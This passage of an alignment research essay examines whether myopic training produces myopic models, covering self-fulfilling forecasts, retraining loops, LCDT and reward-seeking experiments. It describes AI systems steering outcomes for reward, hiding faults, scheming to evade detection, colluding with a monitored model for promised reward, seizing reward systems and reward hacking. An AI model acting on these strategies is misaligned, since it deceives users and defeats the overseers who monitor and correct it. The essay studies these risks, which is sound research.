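The expression on the left treats the outcome as fixed and gives the change that would have made the forecast fit it better. Ordinary gradient training follows this expression and, under suitable conditions, settles on a forecast that matches the outcome. The expression on the right also includes the forecast's effect on the outcome. Policy gradients in reinforcement learning follow this second expression because they reinforce any forecast that scored highly, whatever the reason. A one-step objective can therefore reward self-fulfilling forecasts even with γ at 0 and no outer loop. Oesterheld and colleagues add that a search over training settings would also favour steering if it selected settings by their accumulated score.

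Their example of a bank run shows how much this can matter. A newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Under their formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each match the probability of a run that they produce. Repeated retraining settles at 10% if it starts from a forecast below 60%, and at 90% if it starts from one above. Under a standard quadratic scoring rule, the 10% and 90% forecasts both have an expected score of 0.82. But the AI would have an expected score of 0.89 if it announced that a run was certain, even though the run would then happen only about 95% of the time. An AI trained to maximise this score would therefore have a reason to cause the run.

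Choosing a better scoring rule helps only in simple cases. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when there are two possible outcomes and forecasts have a limited effect on them, a suitable rule can make the best-scoring forecast as accurate as desired. With three or more outcomes, no rule can do this. They also mention a remedy for reinforcement learning called decoupled approval, which samples the action the agent carries out separately from the one the overseer judges, so that an action's effects cannot raise its own approval.

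Another remedy is to score only forecasts that nobody has read. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, in which a random process occasionally hides the system's answer from everyone and an automatic check later compares it with what happened. Only these hidden answers earn a reward, so the system gains nothing by influencing its readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with the kind of diagram used for MONA, because no path in the diagram leads from the world that people actually influence to the reward.

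Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When the public sees a forecast, a company makes 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. If it would have made 6 without a forecast, the trained oracle forecasts 6 and the company makes 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would come true. Removing the incentive therefore makes the oracle's answer wrong when people read it. The method fails if developers respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first can then be rewarded for predicting a world that the second has influenced.

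### Training on text that models have written

Language models already have this kind of feedback loop, because the text they write ends up in later training data. Once the training text depends on the model, next-token prediction is no longer guaranteed to score predictions without regard to their consequences. But if developers only train the next version to imitate the new mixture of text, the loop will tend to stabilise rather than push future text toward a particular outcome.

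Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses this case with a mixture that contains a fraction λ of text from the latest model and 1 − λ of fresh human text. If each new model fits its data perfectly, its difference from the human distribution $P^*$ shrinks every round:

$$P_t - P^* = \lambda^t\,(P_0 - P^*)$$

With 90% generated text, 35% of the original difference remains after ten rounds. If developers also keep all the old data, the difference shrinks much more slowly. With 10% fresh text in each new batch, halving the remaining difference eventually requires increasing the total number of rounds about a thousandfold. With no fresh text, the ideal model never changes. Hardt's result is a theorem rather than an experiment with language models. Real models learn from limited samples, and he cites earlier work in which repeated training on generated text degraded them.

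Selection could turn this drift into steering. In the earlier example, documents continue with either A or B, and the text after A adds 1 to the loss while the text after B adds 3. A model that writes its own training data and produces A half the time has an expected loss of 2.69. If another version drifts by chance until it writes A 90% of the time, its loss on its own text falls to 1.53. Developers who kept whichever version best predicted its own text would choose the second, although no update had rewarded it for avoiding B. The second version's loss on the original human documents would be 3.20, so developers who compared versions on fixed human text would choose the first.

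However, human text may not stay fixed for long. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports that people's vocabulary has shifted even in unscripted podcast conversations. In the paper's experiment, the effect persisted under distraction and carried over to new contexts. The paper concludes that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for training. In Hardt's terms, $P^*$ would itself move towards the model, so collecting fresh text would not remove all of the model's influence.

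*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a study of bias in models trained on their own text, separates two ways earlier versions can influence later ones. In one condition, every round restarts from the same model trained on human text, so past rounds affect later ones only through the new data. In the other, each round continues from the previous model, whose weights also preserve the effects of data the researchers have since discarded. A similar comparison could show how much any steering depends on keeping successful weights.

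### Training on conversations with users

For a loop through users to occur, the model has to change what people do, and their changed behaviour has to enter later training. Recent evidence for the first step comes from *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. People whose model remembered earlier conversations or used a survey about them differed from the others in how they sought advice and shared information. The study shows that a model's design can affect the data it receives from users, but the researchers did not retrain any model on the results.

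Logs from real services are harder to interpret. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) finds that prompts change considerably over time. New users and changing needs could explain this even if the models had no influence on the prompts.

*LLM Biases* (2026) considers the second part with a mathematical model of people who let an assistant choose for them. The logs record the assistant's choices as if they were the users' own, and retraining on these logs increasingly concentrates its recommendations on a few options. Again, this requires no incentive to influence anyone. A restaurant assistant, for example, could come to send everyone to the same place because it keeps imitating its own past advice.

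The incentive is different if developers use the conversations for reinforcement learning, because a rating then rewards any effect the response had on the person before they rated it. Single-query training still does not reward a response for affecting next month's ratings. Long-term effects like that are rewarded only if something outside the weight updates compares versions of the model after those effects have appeared.

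### Choosing a version by how much people use it

Developers could make that comparison when they choose between checkpoints, the saved versions of a model. Suppose that, by chance, one checkpoint from a myopic training run withholds a spreadsheet fault in 5% of conversations and another from the same run does so in 15%. With the scores used earlier, their average totals over two turns are 1.315 and 1.345. If developers keep the checkpoint with the higher total, they select for withholding, even though every training update discouraged it. If the totals have a standard deviation of 0.5, about 4,400 conversations with each checkpoint would usually be enough to detect the difference, which is not many for a popular service.

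A single choice of this kind has limited power because it can only pick the best of the differences that already exist. Population-based training repeated this kind of choice many times, among as many as 1,000 learners. Language-model developers would come closer to this if they trained each new generation from the previous winner, since small preferences could then add up. Myopic updates and better raters would counteract this, and nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger in a real language model.

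The way developers assign users to versions also matters. If each person keeps the same version for a month, a version that makes people dependent on it will benefit from their later visits. If developers instead assign a version at random for every conversation, the other versions will share that benefit, much as in context swapping. Random assignment would not remove the advantage of withholding a fault, because both turns take place in one conversation. It could also fail if users who had adapted to one version rated the others badly, because a version would then still gain from changing its users' habits.

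## Does a myopic objective produce a myopic model?

A myopic objective makes a myopic model more likely but does not guarantee one. Training never rewards a model for having long-term goals, and it penalises the model whenever such goals make its present answer worse. But a model that has a long-term goal and still gives the best answer every time scores the same as a model with no such goal.

In the spreadsheet example, suppose the assistant gives the next turn's score a fraction $w$ of the weight it gives the present one. With the scores used earlier, it withholds a fault only if $w$ is above 0.4. An assistant with $w$ at 0.3 therefore behaves exactly like one with $w$ at 0, and myopic training treats them alike.

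Other conversations could separate the two. If withholding lowered the present score by only 0.02 and still gained 0.5 later, any $w$ above 0.04 would lead to the worse answer, and training would push against it. Varied training can therefore reduce the weight a model gives to the future wherever that weight conflicts with the present score, but it puts no direct pressure on a goal that never conflicts with that score.

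### Which motives does training favour?

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on the motives that training might select, gives a reason why a long-term goal could fade even without such competition. A model that schemes for a later goal has to keep working out that high reward serves that goal. A model that simply wants reward skips this step and behaves the same. If the extra reasoning never changes what the model does in training, it may wither away or never develop. The essay compares several motives that would all produce high-scoring behaviour:

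| What the model wants | Would it give up reward now under a myopic objective? |
|---|---|
| Credit for its present action | No |
| Reward over the whole episode | Yes, for more reward later in the episode |
| Influence over how the deployed model behaves | Yes, if high reward would get it removed |
| A later result that such influence would help with (scheming) | Yes, to keep that influence |

In single-query training, the first two motives are equivalent because each episode has only one action. They also lead to the same behaviour in a long episode with a single reward at the end, because full-return RL then credits every action with that reward. Scoring each action separately, as MONA does, favours the first motive over the second. Redwood Research adds that MONA may produce neither, because a model could instead learn a mix of other drives that happen to score well.

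The third motive is a problem for anyone who expects myopia by default. Developers try to train away the misbehaviour they find. A model that openly grabs reward is easy to notice, so this may leave a model that gives up reward to avoid detection. Redwood Research considers this motive about as plausible as reward-seeking even immediately after training. The evidence for any of these motives is mostly theoretical, and real models will probably have a mixture of them.

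A mixture could matter even if the long-term part is weak. Redwood Research argues that a model could undermine its developers while losing almost no reward and running little risk of discovery, so a small interest in the future would be enough to make it do so. An example is the assistant with $w$ at 0.3 when acting on that weight loses it almost no reward. Redwood also suggests that a model that reflects on its own motives may drift towards the long-term ones, because a desire for immediate reward gives it no reason to preserve that desire.

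### Where long-term goals could come from

A model trained on a myopic objective might still pursue long-term aims by imitating people who have them. For example, a good answer to a question about how a particular company founder would run a business has to follow that founder's long-term aims. Fine-tuning on short tasks may not remove the ability to imitate such people, and a prompt or an unusual situation could bring such a character back. However, training would correct the character whenever its plans made a scored answer worse. The risk is greatest in situations that training never covered, though even there the character might last only as long as the prompt that produced it.

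Simplicity could also favour long-term goals. "Keep the user's spreadsheets free of errors" is shorter than the same goal with "until this conversation ends" added. If training tends to find simple goals that apply in many situations, it might leave out the time limit. But "answer this question well" is just as short and needs no time limit. The argument therefore depends on whether the model learns a goal about the state of the world or a standard for its own answers. A myopic objective directly rewards only the answers, though a model with a goal about the world could also give answers that meet the standard.

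Even a model with only short-term goals might act for the future by making trades. Suppose somebody will give the model what it wants today if it arranges a payment for tomorrow. The model then has a reason to make sure the payment goes through. Copies of one model might make a similar bargain without communicating. Today's copy could reason that yesterday's copy thinks the same way, so if today's copy chooses to help tomorrow's copy, yesterday's copy probably chose to help today's.

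Gradient training would work against this second bargain, since each copy gives up reward for a benefit that its own action did not cause. Plain learners in the prisoner's dilemma against a past self almost always defected for this reason. The bargain could survive where helping sacrifices no reward, or after training has ended. Redwood Research examines a related case, in which separate actions by one model work together to seize control of the reward system. Once the last action has control, it gains nothing by rewarding the earlier ones for their help, so they have little reason to contribute. But rewarding them would take so little that even slight concern for the other actions might be enough to make them cooperate.

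Training could even correct a bad short-term goal by creating a long-term one. Suppose a model prefers one programming language and scores lower when it uses that language where another would be better. If it came to care about which language people will use next year, it might hide its preference now to stop training from removing it, and its score would rise. Correcting the preference directly would also raise the score. The outcome would depend on which change to the weights is easier to find, and nobody has shown that creating a long-term goal is easier. The model would also have to understand that training can change it. Redwood Research's point about unused reasoning applies here too, because the preference, once hidden, would have no effect on the model's answers.

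### Goals that reach beyond the episode

Developers may also deliberately train models to have long-term goals. Carlsmith worries about such training whether it uses long episodes or short ones designed to produce long-term optimisation.

Training on long episodes teaches a model to represent distant results and choose its present steps to bring them about. After training on month-long projects, a model may only have to lose track of the deadline for its goal to extend past it. A model trained on five-minute tasks can do well without planning beyond the task, so it would need to learn much more before it could pursue a goal for next year. Training penalises either model for sacrificing reward within the episode for something afterwards, but the model trained on long episodes is already closer to having a goal that extends beyond the episode.

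In harmlessness training, raters can judge a response in a short episode by its likely distant effects. A rater who marks down instructions for making a poison is thinking about someone who might be hurt weeks later. The objective is still myopic, but the marks fit the goal "avoid causing harm" well, and that goal concerns events long after the conversation. The model might learn that goal, or it might learn a list of topics to refuse. Both would earn the same marks as long as the list covered the training questions.

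Many developers would prefer the goal, because they want an assistant with a lasting character that holds up in situations nobody listed. They can teach part of this character without any reward. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list of research questions that followed a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, cites a 2026 finding by Kutasov and colleagues that training on documents taught a model its constitution, a written account of the character its developers want, better than training on example chats did. A model that learns in this way to care about people's long-term welfare is not myopic, and its developers never meant it to be. A wish to prevent harm is closer to the kind of goal that Carlsmith worries about than a wish to avoid contributing to harm, because it could justify long plans, while a refusal can be enough to avoid contributing.

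### The argument that the horizon makes no difference

A more sweeping objection to myopic training, which critics made in 2020, is that it favours the same kind of thinking as full-return RL. The argument starts from a mathematical equivalence. Let $M(s, a)$ be the approval that an overseer gives to action $a$ in state $s$, and define a reward

$$R(s, a, s') = M(s, a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s', a')$$

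where $s'$ is the next state. An agent trained on the full return of $R$ will, at its best, choose the same actions as a myopic agent trained on $M$. In the tap example, immediate instructions had a MONA score of 7 and the clarifying question had 9. Suppose that the second turn is the last, and that the best scores available there are 4 after the instructions and 8 after the question. With γ at 1, the new rewards for the first reply are 7 − 4 = 3 and 9 − 8 = 1. The second turn then adds 4 or 8, which brings the totals back to 7 and 9.

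Every myopic set-up of this kind therefore has a long-horizon counterpart with the same best policy. The critics then argue that a myopic objective can reward long-term planning. If approval reflects how useful an action will be later, an agent can score well under either objective by working out what the action will lead to.

In the third step, the critics argue that approval is either open to manipulation or too weak to train a capable agent. Suppose a model writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and its plan for the book includes propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest. If the prediction is detailed enough to include the propaganda, it may sway the overseer into rewarding the plan. If it is too vague for that, the critics argue, it will also be too vague for the overseer to reward other plans that depend on fine detail, such as making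 the right bolts for a rocket months before anyone assembles it.

Defenders of myopic training accept the equivalence but deny that it matters in practice. They say nobody would choose the twin reward, because the agent would have to rediscover which actions deserve credit after the overseer had already worked that out. They care about which kind of feedback people can give without serious mistakes. In a well-known failure, an agent playing a boat-racing game went round in circles to collect points. The reward for points encouraged this, but a person asked to approve each move would not have approved it. They argue that a small mistake in approval usually makes one action slightly too attractive, whereas one in a reward can make a disastrous strategy earn the most reward.

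Proponents have two answers to the problem of manipulation. The overseer could use AI assistance to stay more capable than the agent, so that it can recognise propaganda when forecasting the agent's effects. Alternatively, training could reward the agent only for matching what the overseer would have done, so its score would not depend on any forecast of its effects. Critics doubt that either method could produce agents as capable as those trained on results.

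The defenders also argue that a dangerous strategy would need the overseer to approve many separate steps. This argument is weaker if the overseer's mistakes are systematic. The equivalence, however, assumes that the agent cannot interfere with its training. If an agent could raise its feedback at some later step, full-return RL would reward it for reaching that step, and myopic training would not. The critics replied that an agent would be unlikely to discover such interference by chance, so one that managed it must already have had that goal. This reply is less reassuring now that agents deliberately search for such opportunities, as OpenAI's did in the attack on Hugging Face.

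The equivalence does show that a horizon of one is no protection by itself, for the same reason that a learned value function can bring back a hack. The two sides hardly disagree about how the trained model thinks. Defenders in this debate granted that myopic training is not particularly likely to produce myopic thinking in a generally intelligent system. The theorem behind MONA likewise covers only the incentives in the objective, not which policy training will find.

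### Building myopia into the decision procedure

If training cannot guarantee a myopic model, one could try to specify how a myopic model should make decisions and then look for a way to build it. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) proposes a decision procedure for such a model. It starts from causal decision theory, in which an agent uses a causal model of the world to choose the action with the best expected consequences. An agent that follows LCDT, or "lonely" causal decision theory, first cuts the last link on every path in its causal model that leads from its current decision to another agent's decision or to one of its own future decisions. It then chooses as if its action could not change what any agent decides, including its later self.

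The proposal tests this on a simple model of deception. An agent cannot tell whether it is in training, where an overseer is watching, or in deployment. If it defects in training, it gets 1 and the overseer stops it. If it cooperates, it goes on to deployment, where defecting earns 4 and cooperating to the end earns nothing. With one decision in each place, an agent that defects with probability $p$ expects

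$$p + 4p(1 - p)$$

This is highest at $p = 5/8$, at about 1.56, compared with 1 for always defecting. An ordinary planner therefore cooperates some of the time for a chance to defect later. The LCDT agent ignores its effect on the overseer, so only the deployment case influences its choice, and it always defects. Its designers want this result because the overseer then catches the agent in training.

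LCDT also handles a case where an agent has to copy a person's choices repeatedly and could make the last round easier by copying badly in all the earlier ones. Because the agent assumes it cannot influence the person, it copies correctly every time. A milder version, which lets the agent consider its influence on one further decision but none after it, fails this test.

LCDT greatly limits what an agent can do. An LCDT agent would see no point in asking someone to open a door, because it assumes that asking cannot change what they do. A commenter on the proposal points out that if a person in the agent's environment supplies its reward, the agent becomes indifferent to that reward and rates all behaviour as equally good. The designers instead want to use such agents as simulators. Their main example is an idealised process in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves,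 who can consult further copies. An agent can imitate this process without influencing anybody.

LCDT can prevent an agent from deceiving people only if the agent's model marks them as agents. If the model represents a person as a collection of cells, with no single part that counts as an agent, LCDT permits the deception. It also allows long plans that do not rely on influencing anyone's decisions. The proposal gives the example of starting a paperclip factory. The agent may take the first step if it expects its later self to carry on regardless of what it does now. If it assumes that it will do nothing afterwards, it has no reason to begin.

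LCDT also leaves open how the agent would learn about the world. It governs how an agent uses a world model to choose actions, but some other process has to learn that world model. This process might be powerful, and LCDT would not make it myopic. LCDT describes one kind of myopia precisely, but for now the proposal does not include a training method that reliably produces an agent with it. An ordinary myopic objective might produce a model that uses LCDT, or one that plans freely and earns the same score.

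### Would a reward-seeker respond to distant rewards?

A reward-seeking model might still be influenced by events far in the future if it thinks that someone could reward it later for what it does today. Redwood Research discusses a model that monitors another for dangerous behaviour. The monitored model could promise to reward the monitor after taking over if the monitor lets an attack through. The monitor might believe this promise because keeping it would take few resources, or it might care only about the reward it expects from its developers in the near future. Redwood Research suggests that developers could delete the monitor's records, which would make it impossible to train on that decision later. The scenario is speculative, but it shows that two reward-seekers with the same training could behave very differently if they had different ideas of when reward can arrive.

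Arun's *Recursive forecasting* considers the opposite problem, a model that responds too little to distant results. In its invented example, a model forecasts events up to a month away very well because training scored those forecasts against what happened. Training scored longer-range forecasts by a reward model's immediate rating. Asked in August about an election in November, the model gives an answer that is more polished but less accurate than its short-term forecasts. It was capable of a better forecast, but none of its goals depended on the election.

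The proposed remedy is a chain of short forecasts. In August the model predicts its September forecast, in September its October forecast, and in October the result. A month after each forecast, developers reward the model for matching the next forecast or, for the last one, the result. This encourages every forecast to track the election, although the model never predicts more than a month ahead. A bias shared by every forecast could add up. If each one leaned two percentage points towards one candidate, the August forecast would be six points out, though training would penalise the lean at every step.

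The method fails if the forecasts influence the election, or if the model doubts that its developers will give the later rewards. But if it works, a strictly myopic model would give careful answers about the distant future, so useful long-term work is poor evidence that a model has long-term goals.

### Testing models for myopia

Tests on real models have not yet settled the question. A 2022 experiment looked for steering in InstructGPT, a group of OpenAI models tuned to follow instructions. More than 1,000 prompts offered two statements, labelled A and B, and asked the model to choose each with equal probability. Often one statement was toxic and the other harmless. Three of the four InstructGPT models tested leaned towards the letter of the harmless statement, compared with the untuned GPT-3 models and with control prompts. Since the letters are neutral, the experimenters first took this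 as a sign that the models were choosing a letter based on the words that would follow it.

They later found a simpler explanation. The toxic statement was already in the prompt, next to its letter, so without anticipating anything, a model could have learned to avoid letters next to swearing. They planned a follow-up with two kinds of prompt, one that asks only for a letter and one that implies the model will then repeat the statement. If the model avoided the toxic statement's letter more strongly in the second case, that would suggest that the words to come affect its choice.

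Even that result would be hard to interpret. A model might avoid the toxic option because a prompt describes the model as inoffensive, because developers trained it to imitate a model with such a prompt, or because they rewarded whole conversations for being inoffensive. All three models would be likely to write inoffensive text, and they could behave identically. The experimenters would call the first model myopic and would lean towards calling the third non-myopic, so their judgement depends on how developers trained the model. Most of the InstructGPT models in the experiment had learned by imitating highly rated text, not by reinforcement learning.

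Steering within a response would not show that a model looks beyond it, since single-query training already rewards a first word that leads to a good ending. A test for such steering concerns myopia from one token to the next, which has little bearing on whether a model would give up reward today for something next month. Another proposed test looks for a rare word that introduces very predictable text. If such a word follows "this" once in 10,000 cases, an accurate predictor gives it a probability of 0.01%, and a model that gives it a much higher probability might be steering towards text that is easy to predict. This test suits pretrained models, whose training encourages steering the least.

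Researchers can also ask a model whether it would prefer a small reward now or a larger one later. People usually consider patience sensible, so a model that imitates a sensible person will choose the larger reward whatever its own motives are. Its stated preference is therefore weak evidence of what it would do when waiting means giving something up.

In newer work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*) change what a model believes and test whether its behaviour changes to match. They train models further on invented documents that describe what graders and other authorities prefer but never demonstrate the behaviour. If a model then does what it thinks the grader wants, it is sensitive to reward in the way a reward-seeker would be.

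Reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking. Apollo Research reports that a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, trained to reward-hack shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 86% on average, compared with 33% for the unmodified model. In another comparison, an earlier checkpoint was far less sensitive to the grader's preference than a later one. MLST, a podcast that interviewed three of the researchers, points out that the results for OpenAI's o3 come from an intermediate checkpoint without safety training. They may therefore not describe the model that people used.

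This is better evidence about motives than the steering test, because the experimenters changed a belief about reward and saw the behaviour change. But they varied only what graders want, not when the reward arrives or what the model could do with it later. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* acknowledges that the results fit two kinds of model equally well. One has pleasing the grader as its only goal, and could be entirely myopic. The other pleases the grader as a means to another goal, which could be years away.

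One proposal on the list is to separate them by changing a model's beliefs about whether graders have any power over its long-term goals. A model whose only goal is to please the grader should behave the same either way. The method's weaknesses would also affect this test. Models often failed to recall the invented facts while working on a difficult task, and the researchers did not broadly check whether the extra training changed unrelated behaviour.

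Redwood Research describes a more direct test of a model's time horizon. Developers would offer a model real control over its own training inside an isolated container and tell it honestly what they were doing. A model that seeks only the present episode's reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if its developers would then not deploy it, while a model that seeks later influence should decline. Declining could also mean that the model is well behaved or that it does not believe the offer. If developers trained models on the test's outcome, a reward-seeker might learn to distrust the test.
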